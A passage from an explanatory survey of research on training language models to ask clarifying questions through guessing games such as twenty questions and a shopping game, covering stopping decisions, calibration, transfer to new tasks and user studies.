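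If a guesser had four equally likely candidates and its first guess ended the game, it would win 25% of the time by guessing immediately, and every time by first asking two questions that each halve the candidates. That would give it a reason to learn the difference between a possible answer and a certain one. To teach a model when to stop asking, a game needs to make the first answer final and include some requests that are clear from the start.

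### Which facts are missing

Huang's team built MT-InfoSeek, a set of tests that measures how well existing models determine what information they still need. It contains 5,251 problems from mathematics, logic, biology, medicine and general knowledge. Some problems have several versions with the same opening information but different hidden answers, for a total of 9,006 tasks. A model can't do well on problems with several versions by always choosing the most likely answer.

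The tests rely on the idea of a minimal sufficient set. This is the smallest set of unknown facts that always settles the answer, whatever those facts turn out to be. In the team's example, the guesser knows that an animal can swim, which leaves four possibilities:

| Animal | Gills | Lays eggs | Feathers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shark | yes | yes, in some species | no |
| Dolphin | no | no | no |
| Penguin | no | yes | yes |
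| Turtle | no | yes | no |

The minimal sufficient set contains all three facts. Without the fact about gills, a turtle can't be told apart from an egg-laying shark. Without the fact about eggs, it can't be told apart from a dolphin, and without the fact about feathers, it can't be told apart from a penguin.

Some animals can be identified with fewer questions. If the target is the shark, a question about gills is enough. Huang and colleagues write that the penguin requires all three facts, but this seems to be a mistake, since the penguin is the only one of the four with feathers. The turtle is the one that can require all three.

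The main measure is final sufficiency, the share of tasks in which the model had enough information to determine the answer by the time it stopped asking questions. A task counts even if the model then answers incorrectly, but not if it guesses correctly without enough information.

The team tested GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's open gpt-oss models and a range of Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, without training any of them on the tasks. The results are clearest on the logic problems. Each problem lists some facts and rules about a person called Alice, such as that she is smart if she is plain and proud. The model has to work out whether she has a certain trait.

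In one test, the models only had to say how many facts were missing. They almost never said that nothing was missing (0.6% of problems), but they usually underestimated the number. When two facts were missing, they guessed too low more than four times as often as too high. GPT-5 was right in 93.5% of problems with one missing fact, 50.0% with two and 25.5% with three.

Knowing how many facts they needed helped the models only a little, because they still had to work out which ones. Gemini 3 Flash picked the right pair of facts in 22.0% of problems without the number and 34.5% with it. For sets of three, GPT-5 scored 17.5% without the number and 16.5% with it.

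### Stopping too early and too late

In the full task, a model could ask about one of Alice's traits per turn, for up to ten turns, and answer whenever it chose. These are the results for logic problems with three missing facts:

| Model | Ended without enough information | Stopped as soon as it had enough | Had enough but kept asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.5% | 14.0% | 81.5% |
| gpt-oss-120B, high effort | 9.7% | 8.8% | 81.5% |
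| GPT-5-mini | 14.2% | 6.8% | 79.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 59.5% | 13.5% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.0% | 9.0% | 29.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 72.5% | 4.2% | 23.3% |

None of these models was good at stopping at the right moment. GPT-5 rarely answered too early, but it usually asked more questions than it needed to, averaging 2.1 when only one fact was missing. The Gemini models and Qwen3-30B asked fewer needless questions mainly because they often answered before they had enough information.

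Accuracy scores hide much of this because a model can guess correctly without enough information. Qwen3-30B had enough information in 27.5% of these tasks but answered 61.8% of all the tasks correctly. A model that answered correctly whenever it had enough information and tossed a coin otherwise would have scored about 64%.

The ranking also depends on the subject. When four facts were missing from problems about the stable state a gene network will reach, Gemini 3.1 Pro gathered enough information 90.6% of the time and GPT-5 only 62.8%. A model that stops asking too early on one kind of problem may do well on another, which is a reason to test stopping on more than one task.

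The instructions for the logic problems warned the models that the opening facts were insufficient and told them to ask questions first. Without this warning, final sufficiency fell by 14.1 percentage points for Qwen3-4B but hardly changed for GPT-5-mini. Users don't normally give such a warning, so weaker models probably answer too early more often in ordinary use than in these tests.

To test how much of the problem came from stopping too early, the team used a program that rejected any answer given before the third question on problems with three missing facts. The program then told the model to ask again. Final sufficiency, the share of tasks in which the model ended with enough information, rose from 27.5% to 53.2% for Qwen3-30B and from 56.0% to 65.7% for Qwen3-4B, with no clear change for GPT-5-mini or gpt-oss-20B. Qwen3-30B could therefore find many of the missing facts when it had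 to keep asking. But it still ended without enough information in nearly half of the tasks, so it also chose some questions badly.

A poor first question did little harm if the model asked again. In the logic problems, models that missed a needed fact on the first turn but found one on the second did almost as well as those that found one immediately.

MT-InfoSeek also includes twenty questions. With GPT-5-mini as the answerer, the models found these shares of the targets:

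| Guesser | 111 common animals, places, foods and objects | 200 other things |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.1% | 42.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.7% | 33.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 42.3% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 27.9% | 26.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 22.5% | 13.5% |
| gpt-oss-20B, medium effort | 17.1% | 11.0% |

With Qwen3-30B as the answerer, GPT-5 found only 39.6% and 34.0%, so the results depend partly on who answers.

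These losses provide little evidence about premature answers, because a wrong guess didn't end the game here either. GPT-5's games with common targets lasted 17 turns on average. By the end, the answers had typically narrowed a pool of 405 candidates to the equivalent of three or four. The models' later questions often failed to distinguish between the similar candidates that remained.

### A game that mixes clear and ambiguous requests

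In Khebour and Krishnaswamy's shopping game, unlike in plain twenty questions, naming an item ends the episode, and about two-thirds of the requests need no question. A right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −1, and each question subtracts 0.1, with a limit of three questions.

The requests come from SIMMC 2.1, a collection of conversations about items in pictures of shops. The model reads the conversation and a list of the items the user could mean, with their brands, prices, ratings, sizes and positions, but not their colours. It can ask about one of these properties or answer by naming an item. A scripted user always answers its questions truthfully.

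In one episode, the user asks "How highly rated is that one?" and could mean any of seven garments. The best first question is about the available sizes. The reply, medium only, leaves two garments with the same brand, price and rating. A real assistant could then answer 2.9, because the user only wanted the rating. But the game rewards finding the exact item even when the difference doesn't matter to the user, so the model has to ask about position to tell the two apart. The model could also get the right answer by asking the scripted user for the rating, which a real customer asking this question presumably wouldn't know.

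To determine how many questions each episode needs, an ideal player (a program that knows the target) repeatedly asks the question that best splits the remaining items. Of the 2,483 test episodes, 1,701 need no question, 550 need one and 184 need two. The other 48 need at least three or, in a few cases, cannot be resolved by any set of allowed questions.

Khebour and Krishnaswamy first tested an untrained Qwen2.5-7B, telling it only that it was a shopping assistant and should respond to the user. It asked a question in 51.9% of the clear episodes but asked none in 73.9% of the ambiguous ones. In 52.0% of the ambiguous episodes, it gave a wrong answer without asking anything, which the researchers call hallucinated certainty. Its average reward was 0.486, compared with 0.584 when the prompt told it to answer immediately.

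The 51.9% figure is misleading because the program counted any reply that ended with a question mark as a question, including "Is there anything else you need help with?" In a separate set of 960 episodes, 234 of the 368 opening replies that counted as questions were offers of this kind, and only six asked which item the user meant. The untrained model's main problem was that it almost never tried to clarify the request.

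The model's own confidence was a somewhat better guide. In another test, a program let the model ask only when it gave its best candidate a probability below 60%. The model never asked in clear episodes, but it also failed to ask in 40.2% of ambiguous ones, and its reward was 0.646. The cut-off was probably too low, since the threshold worked out earlier for these rewards was 95%.

### What training changed

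Khebour and Krishnaswamy trained the model to imitate the ideal player, then used the result as the starting point for three reinforcement learning methods. GRPO and ArCHer are the methods described earlier. BACE is their own method and trains only the choice between asking and answering. These are the test results, averaged over five runs for the reinforcement learning methods:

| Training | Reward | Accuracy | Right number of questions, two needed | Right number of questions, three or more needed |
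|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.486 | 78.2% | 4.9% | 6.2% |
| Imitation | 0.938 | 99.0% | 89.1% | 66.7% |
| Imitation, then GRPO | 0.926 | 98.3% | 70.2% | 35.0% |
| Imitation, then ArCHer | 0.918 | 97.9% | 64.7% | 34.2% |
| Imitation, then BACE | 0.940 | 99.2% | 85.3% | 83.3% |

All the trained models asked a question in nearly every ambiguous episode and in none of the clear ones. But the list of items makes this decision easy, because a clear episode lists one item and an ambiguous episode lists several. The model learned to tell them apart almost perfectly from 150 episodes. Real requests, such as one for a flight to San Jose, don't come with a list of what they could mean.

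The decision to stop is a better test after the first question, because the list in the prompt stays the same and the model has to work out which items the replies have ruled out. In one episode, the user asks about a grey jacket and there are eight candidates. Asking about the brand leaves five, and asking whether the jacket is on the left or right leaves two. At that point, the models trained with GRPO and ArCHer name the wrong jacket, while the imitating model and BACE ask whether it is at the top or bottom and then name the right one.

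Reinforcement learning on the score made some premature answers more common than they were after imitation. In one of the five GRPO runs, the model stopped asking second questions after about 8,000 training episodes. By the end, it answered after a single question in 84% of the episodes that needed more. One likely reason is that only about 9% of the training episodes needed more than one question, so stopping early lowered the overall score only slightly.

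The GRPO results are also inconsistent. All five runs asked a question in every ambiguous test episode, but the averages for the separate set of 960 episodes imply that one run never asked anything.

### Training only the decision to ask or answer

BACE keeps the imitating model fixed. At each turn, that model writes both a question and an answer, and a second component, the chooser, picks one. A program tracks the items that still fit the replies, lists them in the prompt, and gives the chooser their count and other facts, such as how many questions remain.

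The chooser first learns from direct comparisons. At each point in 150 training episodes, the program tries answering immediately, then goes back and tries asking a question before answering. The difference in score measures how much the question helped. The chooser then trains on the rewards from about 11,000 more episodes.

After training, more than 99% of the chooser's decisions follow a rule that a programmer could have written by hand: ask as long as more than one item remains. GRPO and ArCHer didn't have the program's list of remaining items. The list and the count may account for much of BACE's advantage, so the comparison doesn't show that its learning method is better.

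The chooser's decision depends heavily on what the replies have ruled out. In one experiment, researchers changed its inputs as if the replies had ruled nothing out, and it reversed its decision in 218 of 272 positions where only one item was left.

BACE's advantage over plain imitation is small. It asked the right number of questions and named the right item in 27 of the 48 hardest episodes, compared with 23 for imitation. The two methods performed almost equally when two questions were needed. Each BACE run also took about 18 hours on one graphics processor, compared with about three for imitation. Shorter training could fail, as in one brief run that swung between asking and not asking and ended up answering 21.6% of ambiguous requests without asking a question.

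BACE may be more useful when the ideal player's examples are scarce. A model trained to imitate fewer examples scored 0.908 alone and 0.945 with a chooser trained on 2,000 episodes. The model's questions were weaker, so it often needed more of them, but the chooser kept it asking until one item was left.

### Why imitating an ideal player worked so well

Imitation did poorly in several of the earlier experiments because the example games contained bad play. Here the examples came from a program whose moves are close to the best possible under the game's rewards. The model also saw the right move at every turn, including when to stop. With GRPO and ArCHer, the model had to learn the right moves from scores, and it already played so well before this training that it had little room to improve.

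Such examples are hard to obtain outside a game. The ideal player needs to know the target, all the possible items and exactly which ones each reply rules out. Imitation also needed many examples to learn when to stop:

| Training episodes | Reward | Accuracy when two or more questions are needed |
|---|---|---|
| 150 real | 0.688 | 33% |
| 11,035 real | 0.908 | 71% |
| 11,035 real and 18,600 synthetic | 0.938 | 88% |

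The researchers made the synthetic episodes from real ones by removing some candidates and choosing a new target. This gave them many more examples that needed two or three questions.

Imitation also doesn't teach the model the penalty for asking a question. If that penalty were 1.5 points, guessing between two items would be better than asking, but the imitating model would still ask. Training on the ideal player's moves treats a needless question and a wrong answer as equally serious mistakes, although the wrong answer loses 20 times as many points.

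The high accuracy doesn't always mean the model found what the shopper wanted. In about half of the ambiguous test episodes, the rest of the recorded conversation didn't identify a single item, so the researchers used the first of two possible items as the target or picked one at random. The scripted user's answers matched that choice, so the game was still fair even if the original shopper wanted a different item.

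The shopping game shows that training can greatly reduce premature answers when the possible answers are known and the first answer is final. Rewarding the right moves also nearly eliminated early commitments in the visual puzzles of Sin and colleagues. Neither experiment tested whether training on plain twenty questions has this effect.

### Confidence before and after training

No published study appears to have measured calibration before and after training on guessing games, so it is unknown whether such training makes models less overconfident. Fewer premature answers wouldn't show that it does, because a model could learn to ask another question and still state 90% confidence in every guess.

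There is evidence that untrained models are badly overconfident in these games. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, gave four Llama and Qwen models fixed transcripts of twenty questions and guess my city. After each answer in the transcript, the model named its best guess and rated its confidence. The team grouped the guesses by how far through the game they came and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy:

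$$\text{InfoECE}=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\left|\text{acc}_b-\text{conf}_b\right|$$

B is the number of groups, and acc_b and conf_b are the average accuracy and confidence in group b. In guess my city, Llama-3.1-70B was right 18.6% of the time but stated about 81% confidence on average. Its calibration error was 65.5 percentage points, and Qwen2.5-72B's was 67.0. Having the models reason before rating their confidence didn't fix their calibration.

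A different question gave better results for some models. The team asked the model whether the clues were enough to show that the guess was the only correct answer, and used the probability it gave to "yes" as its confidence. This reduced Llama-3.1-70B's error to 5.3 points in guess my city and 13.1 in twenty questions. Qwen2.5-72B's error fell to 28.3 points in guess my city but stayed at 45.9 in twenty questions.

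However, a model can guess correctly even when the clues are insufficient. If they leave two possible cities, a guess has a 50% chance of being right. A perfect judge of sufficiency would therefore look underconfident by this measure. Llama's error was low partly because its accuracy and its estimates of sufficiency were both low.

An estimate used to decide when to stop asking should rise with useful information, not with the length of the conversation. Zhang and colleagues tested this by adding an exchange that contained no clue, such as asking whether a hint was valid and hearing yes. In the game Guess My City, Llama-3.1-70B's estimate that it had enough information to answer fell from 14.3% to 3.0% after the empty exchange but rose to 27.6% after a real clue. Qwen2.5-72B's estimate did not distinguish the two, falling by 12 to 13 points in both cases. When the team instead asked Qwen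 whether its guess was true, its confidence rose by 14.6 points after the empty exchange.

The closest evidence on training comes from *Prospective Hindsight* (2026), which studies confidence during reinforcement learning on tasks other than guessing games. It reports that overconfident failures made up 34.1% of attempts on single-turn tasks but only 4 to 5% on multi-turn assistant tasks. The more common error on the multi-turn tasks was doubting a correct action, which happened in 13.8 to 34.5% of attempts, depending on the training method. These figures don't show that training caused the difference, because the tasks differed and the figures combine results from throughout training. But an assistant that doubts correct answers would tend to ask needless questions, so a study of game training would need to measure underconfidence too.

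## Transfer to new games and simulated service tasks

A model that has learned to guess targets such as "gloves" or Jakarta is useful outside the game only if some of its skill carries over to other tasks, which researchers call transfer. They can test transfer with new targets in a familiar game, with a new game, or with a task that resembles real work, such as finding out why a customer's refrigerator is beeping. Most results so far concern new targets, and a guesser can do well on those while still depending on the rules of the one game it was trained on.

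### How PAPRIKA learns from ten games

Tajwar and colleagues built their ten games for PAPRIKA, a method that trains a model on its own play. Llama-3.1-8B first plays each training target 20 times, or 100 times in Mastermind, where it seldom wins. The attempts have to differ for training to compare them, so the team makes the model's word choice unusually random. To keep the sentences coherent, the team excludes any word less than 30% as likely as the most likely one.

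In these attempts, the model found 84% of the twenty questions training targets at least once and solved 96% of the customer service cases. But it found only 45% of the Wordle words, and under PAPRIKA the model learns nothing from a target it never finds.

The model first imitates its own wins. For each target, the team keeps one win of each length, which gives 17,181 games, about half of them from twenty questions and guess my city. The next stage uses 5,260 pairs of games, at most one pair per target. Each pair compares the model's quickest win with a randomly chosen game for the same target that it lost or won much more slowly.

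For any game g, the training program measures how much more likely the model has become to write its side of the conversation:

$$D(g)=\sum_t\log\frac{\pi(a_t\mid h_t)}{\pi_0(a_t\mid h_t)}$$

Here a_t is what the model wrote on turn t, h_t is the conversation before it, π is the model in training and π₀ is a fixed earlier copy. The answerer's words don't count. Training then increases

$$J=\log\sigma\bigl(\beta\,[D(\text{better})-D(\text{worse})]\bigr)+\frac{\alpha}{L}\sum_t\log\pi(a_t\mid h_t)$$

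The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the difference counts. The second term trains the model to imitate the better game. In this term, L is the length of the model's text and α is 1.

The comparison needs this second term, the imitation term, to discourage training from making the better game less likely. If training doubles the probability of the better game and halves that of the worse one, the difference between the changes in log probability is ln 2 + ln 2, or 1.39. The difference is also 1.39 if training halves the better game's probability and cuts the worse one's to an eighth, even though the model has become less likely to play well.

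Like whole-game GRPO, PAPRIKA gives credit to every question in the better game, including a lucky guess. Adding the comparisons to imitation training improved the success rate in all four games where this was tested.

### Results on new targets

After training on all ten games, the model's success rate on new targets rose by an average of 47% in relative terms. A gain of that size would raise a 40% success rate to about 59%. The model also needed fewer turns.

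When the target was prime numbers, the trained model found it in eight turns. The untrained model failed in all four attempts, and in one it asked whether the concept could be held in the hand and whether it was a type of rock or mineral. The trained model still made mistakes. When the target was an orca, it asked whether the animal was a shark after learning that it was a mammal.

The skill also carried over to a version of Wordle with ten guesses and words of either four letters or six to ten. This version differs only slightly from the five-letter game in the training set.

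Tajwar and colleagues also checked whether the games had damaged the model's other abilities:

| Test | What it measures | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Conversation, out of 10 | 7.88 | 8.14 |
| AlpacaEval | Preference over GPT-4 Turbo's replies | 33.6 | 33.5 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 33.5 | 32.8 |
| MATH, hard problems | Competition mathematics | 24.6 | 25.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge | 46.7 | 46.2 |
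| IFEval | Following instructions | 84.4 | 85.4 |

No score changed by more than one point, so training on the games did no visible harm but also didn't noticeably improve the model's general reasoning.

### Leaving one game out of training

To test transfer to a new game, Tajwar's team trained the model on nine of the ten games and tested it on the tenth. The clearest result comes from the button game, in which the model presses buttons 20 times, sees whether each press pays out, and then names the best button. The best button pays out 60 to 70% of the time, and each of the others pays out at most 40% of the time. Training on the other nine games raised the success rate from 42.25% to 62.25%.

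That leaves room for improvement, since with five buttons, pressing each one four times and naming the one that paid out most often would succeed about 76% of the time. In a related test, the model had to collect as much reward as possible while still learning about the buttons. The trained model did better than the untrained one when there were only a few buttons, but its advantage disappeared as the number of buttons grew.

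Success also rose in the other games for which the team reports this comparison, though only minimally in Mastermind. Mastermind probably depends more on exact deduction than on a general habit of exploring. The untrained model failed all 100 attempts at 61% of the training codes.

When the team leaves out twenty questions, the model still trains on a similar game, guess my city, so a gain in twenty questions is weaker evidence of broad transfer than the gain in the button game. Tajwar and colleagues expect some new games to show no benefit, or even a loss, but they expect training on more kinds of game to help. *MindTopo* (2026) reports less encouraging results from a similar experiment with visual puzzles. Models trained on four of the five tasks transferred unevenly to other tasks, and training on several tasks did not guarantee transfer.

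### Choosing which targets to practise on

Playing the games takes more computation than updating the model, so Tajwar's team tried to spend it where the model had most to learn. For twenty questions, they measured this as

$$\nu=\frac{\text{standard deviation of the number of turns}}{\text{average number of turns}}$$

and counted a lost game as 20 turns. If the model always loses, ν is 0, and there is no better game to learn from. If it wins in eight turns half the time and loses otherwise, the average is 14, the standard deviation is 6 and ν is 0.43.

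Measuring ν for every target would require playing all the games, which the team wanted to avoid. Instead, GPT-4o-mini sorted the targets into easy, medium and hard groups. The program then chose among the groups, favouring the one with the highest average ν so far but giving a bonus to those it had rarely tried.

After three rounds with 250 targets each, the average success rate was 1.4% higher than with randomly chosen targets, and the share of targets found at least once in four attempts was 3.3% higher. The gains are small, and the team notes that they depend heavily on how well the groups reflect difficulty.

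### Training on twenty questions alone

With nine training games, it is hard to tell which of them taught the model what it used in the tenth. Auzina and colleagues trained on twenty questions only, using the reward for a rise in the model's belief in the target, and tested their guessers on four other tasks. The table shows how far ΔBelief-RL was ahead of whole-game GRPO, in percentage points of success on a single attempt:

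| Task | Answerer | Test cases | Lead, 1.7-billion-parameter model | Lead, 4-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess my city | Qwen3-14B | 185 | 3.6 | 12.6 |
| Murder mystery | Qwen3-235B | 50 | 24.5 | 28.5 |
| Customer service | Qwen3-235B | 200 | 5.1 | 11.1 |

In the fourth task, user personalisation, DeepSeek-V3.2 plays a person with a detailed life story who makes a vague request, such as asking for a dinner recipe. The guesser has three turns to ask about the person before giving advice, which DeepSeek grades from 1 to 10 using reference answers. Over 1,000 cases, ΔBelief-RL scored up to 15% higher than the other methods; a 15% gain would raise a score of 6 to 6.9.

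These leads come from comparing two ways of training on twenty questions, so they don't show how much that training helped compared with no training. Part of a lead could arise because whole-game GRPO made the model worse at the new task. But ΔBelief-RL also did better than the model that had only imitated example games, so its further training on twenty questions did help on other tasks.

Of the four tasks, Guess my city is the most similar to the training game. ΔBelief-RL's lead over whole-game GRPO shrank there with eight attempts per city, probably because only a few cities remain once the guesser knows the country. In customer service, the lead grew with more attempts, which suggests that ΔBelief-RL solved some cases that whole-game GRPO seldom or never solved, rather than only solving the same cases more reliably.

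The large lead in murder mysteries is harder to interpret. In one case, a housekeeper in Bangladesh has killed her landlord employer with poisoned betel leaves. The ΔBelief guesser opened with a long plan that broke off mid-sentence. In reply, the answerer described the study, gave statements from everyone involved, quoted a journal entry that placed the housekeeper near the dock, and reported that a stained cloth had been found in the cleaning cupboard. All three guessers solved this case in five to seven turns. When the answerer reveals this much without being asked, the game tests whether a model can draw a conclusion and accuse someone at least as much as whether it can ask good questions.

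### What carried over to the vibrating car

The published games about the car with the worn engine mount show more directly what the guessers took with them from twenty questions:

| Training on twenty questions | What the guesser asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | The type of car, then one part after another | Won on turn 16 |
| Imitation, then whole-game GRPO | Mostly the make and model | Lost after 20 turns |
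| Imitation, then ΔBelief-RL | Where the shaking came from, then mostly engine parts | Won on turn 10 |

The ΔBelief guesser's fourth question was whether the shaking came from the engine itself. The customer said yes, and most of the guesser's remaining questions were about the engine. Twenty questions rewards this habit of settling the category before testing its members. The whole-game guesser had a similar habit but used it to narrow down the make of the car, asking about Hondas and Toyotas, rather than the cause of the shaking.

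Some less useful habits carried over too. The ΔBelief guesser asked only yes-or-no questions, although the customer could have answered an open question such as "When does it shake most?" It also treated "I haven't checked" as a no. When the customer gave that reply about the spark plugs, the fuel filter and the air filter, the guesser moved on to another part each time. Answers in twenty questions are almost always yes or no, so the guesser gets no practice from the game in asking someone to go and look.

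The guessers differed in how well they used longer answers. In a game of guess my city with Ujjain as the target, the whole-game guesser asked about ten Indian states one by one. After the fourth, the answerer mentioned that the city was in central India, near the Kshipra river, which points to Madhya Pradesh. The guesser asked about five other states before it asked about Madhya Pradesh, and needed 16 turns to finish. The ΔBelief guesser needed nine turns and named the city as soon as the answerer mentioned a famous temple there.

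The habit of asking yes-or-no questions isn't fixed, either. In one personalisation case, a taxidermist in Mumbai wanted help with a budget. The ΔBelief guesser asked about his income and expenses, his financial goals and how much he could save each month. The whole-game guesser asked whether his goal was long-term, whether it concerned retirement and whether it concerned insurance. All these games are single examples the researchers chose as illustrations, so they show what can carry over but not how often it does.

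### When a game makes a model worse elsewhere

Training on a game can also lower a model's performance on other tasks, which researchers call negative transfer. *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports a possible case with twenty questions. The paper mainly studies an adversarial form of Taboo, in which one player tries to make a second player say a secret word without realising it, while the second player tries to work out the word. It includes twenty questions and guess my city for comparison.

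The model was LLaMA-2-7B, an early open model without training as an assistant. It imitated example games, and in a further stage it trained on games against itself. The researchers then tested it on eight sets of questions, mostly about reasoning. One of them, MMLU, mainly tests general knowledge:

| Training | Average over eight tests | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2 | 45.8 |
| Twenty questions, imitation | 46.4 | 36.9 |
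| Twenty questions, self-play | 47.8 | 37.9 |
| Guess my city, imitation | 49.5 | 46.1 |
| Guess my city, self-play | 48.8 | 45.3 |
| Taboo, imitation | 50.2 | 46.2 |
| Taboo, three rounds of self-play | 52.6 | 47.1 |
| Ordinary instructions, one pass | 48.6 | 35.2 |
| Ordinary instructions, two passes | 50.8 | 44.2 |

Training on twenty questions lowered the average benchmark score, while training on guess my city barely changed it. MMLU accounted for nearly half of the drop after imitation training on twenty questions. But one pass of training on ordinary instructions, without any games, lowered MMLU even more, and a second pass restored most of the loss. The drop may therefore come from training a model like this briefly, rather than from twenty questions itself. PAPRIKA included twenty questions among its ten games and left general knowledge almost unchanged, though it started from a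 model that already followed instructions and trained that model on games it had played itself.

Cheng and colleagues attribute Taboo's better results to its adversarial rules. But their self-play training on Taboo also included ordinary instructions. A model trained to imitate Taboo games and then trained only on those instructions averaged 51.2, compared with 51.7 after the first round of self-play, so the instructions could account for most of that round's gain. Later rounds added about another point.

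Training on other kinds of games has produced clearer losses. *Gym-V* (2026) trained models on one visual game at a time and tested them on four. Most of the gains were limited to the training game, and training on FrozenLake, in which the player crosses a grid without falling into holes, lowered scores on the number puzzle 2048. The paper attributes its worst cases of negative transfer to a "default strategy" that works in training but is wrong in the new task. The whole-game guesser's questions about Hondas look like such a strategy.

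A model can also learn the patterns of one test without gaining the ability the test is supposed to measure. *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025) trained small models with reinforcement learning on problems about what different people know and believe. The models improved on the kinds of problem they practised. On one unfamiliar test, no mix of training problems raised accuracy significantly above the untrained model's 59.2%, and on another, one trained model's accuracy fell from 27% to 14.5%. The training problems weren't guessing games, but a model that asks people questions also has to judge what they are likely to know.

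*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) found that models trained for multi-step tasks transferred better when their training environments gave them more information at each step and required more complex planning. Adding small amounts of irrelevant detail to what the models saw also consistently improved transfer. If the same holds for question-asking, twenty questions is a poor choice because most of its answers are a single word, and customer service and guess my city should transfer better. Researchers could check this by training a separate copy of the same model on each game.

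### Other explanations for the gains

A model may score higher on a new game because it has learned to follow the format, rather than because it gathers information better. In the six PAPRIKA games where a program gives the answers, the model has to write its move between two markers, and one formatting mistake on any turn loses the game. One of these, the button game, has 21 turns. Suppose a model that reaches the end names the best button 65% of the time. It would succeed in 42.5% of games if it broke the format on 2% of turns, and in 62.3% if it did so on 0.2% of turns. That improvement in formatting alone would match the whole reported gain, and the other five games give the model practice in the same format.

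This calculation shows only that the explanation is possible. To test it, researchers would have to report formatting errors separately from wrong choices. *Distilling Visual Agents from Limited Interaction Experience* (2026) did this for models that move through rooms and solve puzzles, and found that models with similar rates of correct formatting and valid moves still had different task scores. Format is also a weaker explanation for games such as customer service, where the model writes ordinary sentences.

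To test whether any practice with long conversations would also help, Tajwar's team trained the same model on 100,000 real conversations between people and a chatbot. The model got worse at every game, but the researchers suspect that this training damaged it generally. Other conversations might still help.

Persistence could also explain the transfer. In most of these games, a wrong guess uses only a turn, so a model that keeps proposing plausible answers will win more often than one that gives up or repeats itself. That would help in customer service and even more in murder mysteries, where there are at most five suspects. The number of turns fell after PAPRIKA, which is somewhat at odds with this explanation, although a model that starts guessing sooner would also finish sooner. A version of customer service in which the first diagnosis is final would separate the effect of persistence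 from that of better questions.

The simulated answerers are also similar. When PAPRIKA leaves customer service out of training, GPT-4o-mini still answers the questions in three of the training games, so the model can learn what kind of question gets a useful reply from it. Qwen3-14B answered questions from Auzina's guessers during training and again in guess my city, and a larger model from the same family answered in the next two tasks. Familiarity with the answerer can't explain the gain in the button game, where an ordinary program gives the payouts, and it is less likely to explain the personalisation results, where DeepSeek plays the user. Format and a familiar answerer could each explain some of the results, but neither explains all of them.

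The starting models were also weak. The only model PAPRIKA trains has 8 billion parameters. The larger of Auzina's two has 4 billion and won just 5% of its games of twenty questions before training. Models like these gain a lot from avoiding basic mistakes, such as repeating questions or asking whether a concept is a rock, which a stronger model may not make. With PAPRIKA, though, a model can learn only from games it wins, so a stronger model would have more games to learn from.

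Nobody appears to have repeated either experiment on a much larger model. Tajwar and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B with two models of similar size, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, but did not train those two. They also tried two small reasoning models, which failed to reach a final answer within 10,000 tokens (short pieces of text). Larger models could still improve at such games, since GPT-5 found only 54% of the common targets in the tests by Huang's team. It is unknown whether improving at them would also make GPT-5 a better assistant.

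## Evidence from ambiguous requests and real users

No published study appears to have trained a model only on guessing games and then tested it with live users. *UserRL* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) came closest, training small Qwen3 models on seven kinds of simulated task. In three, the model must find something hidden: an entity the user is thinking of, the twist in a strange story, or a rule that maps one number to another. These three supplied 1,243 of the 3,426 training cases. The rest involved persuasion, travel booking, tool use and unclear requests.

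Qian and colleagues report that their models could do even better with real users than with simulated ones, because people guided them. But only five people took part, and *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) describes the test as vulnerable to data leakage. Even a larger test couldn't have shown what the games contributed unless the team had also trained a model without them.

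### Recovering details that a request leaves out

Pranav M R and colleagues built a task that lies between a guessing game and a real request. They started with detailed descriptions of photographs. A language model removed between 1 and 15 details from each and rewrote the rest as an ordinary request for a picture. Qwen3-8B asked a simulated user about the picture, then wrote its own full description. The reward was the share of hidden details that this description recovered:

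$$u=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\chi_i$$

Here k is the number of hidden details, and χ_i is 1 if a judge model finds detail i in the new description and 0 otherwise. Recovering three of six details gives 0.5.

Training used only 290 descriptions. On new descriptions, it raised the share of hidden details the model recovered from 27.7% to 78.2% when the model asked one question per detail and the simulated user answered them all. When the model couldn't ask anything, it recovered about 14% both before and after training, so it had learned to ask rather than to guess. When the trained models could decide when to stop, they usually asked fewer questions, and recovery fell by 7 to 13 percentage points.

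The team then tested the model with 76 people over 456 rounds. In each round, a participant saw a photograph, wrote a request meant to reproduce it, and answered up to 15 questions, stopping whenever they liked. Each person used both the trained and the untrained model.

| Average per round | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
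| Words in questions and answers | 194.5 | 266.8 |
| Gain in similarity to the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

The last row compares the final picture with one made from the participant's first request, using a similarity score with a maximum of 1. The gain nearly doubled but was still small, and it doesn't show that people preferred the pictures. The trained model's advantage was clearest after three to five answers, and there was no significant difference after one answer or none.

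Participants answered fewer questions but read and wrote more, because each question was about 21 words longer and each answer about 17 words longer. A turn penalty would not count this extra effort. Some of the time they saved may have been waiting time, since the trained model generated about half as much text, mostly by cutting reasoning that participants never saw.

Participants could answer questions more easily than in many real requests because they could look at the photograph whenever they needed to. The assistant kept asking questions until they stopped it, so this part of the study didn't test whether it would stop on its own once it had enough information.

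### CollabLLM's user study

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, tested a trained model on a more open task, writing a document. They trained it on simulated conversations, not guessing games. For each reply the model might give, GPT-4o-mini plays the user for the next few turns, and the reward is the average score of the resulting conversations:

$$\mathrm{MR}(m)=\mathbb{E}_{f}\left[R(h,m,f\mid g)\right]$$

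Here m is the reply, h the conversation before it, f a simulated continuation and g the user's goal. The score R is a measure of success plus a judge's rating of how engaging the conversation was, minus a penalty for length.

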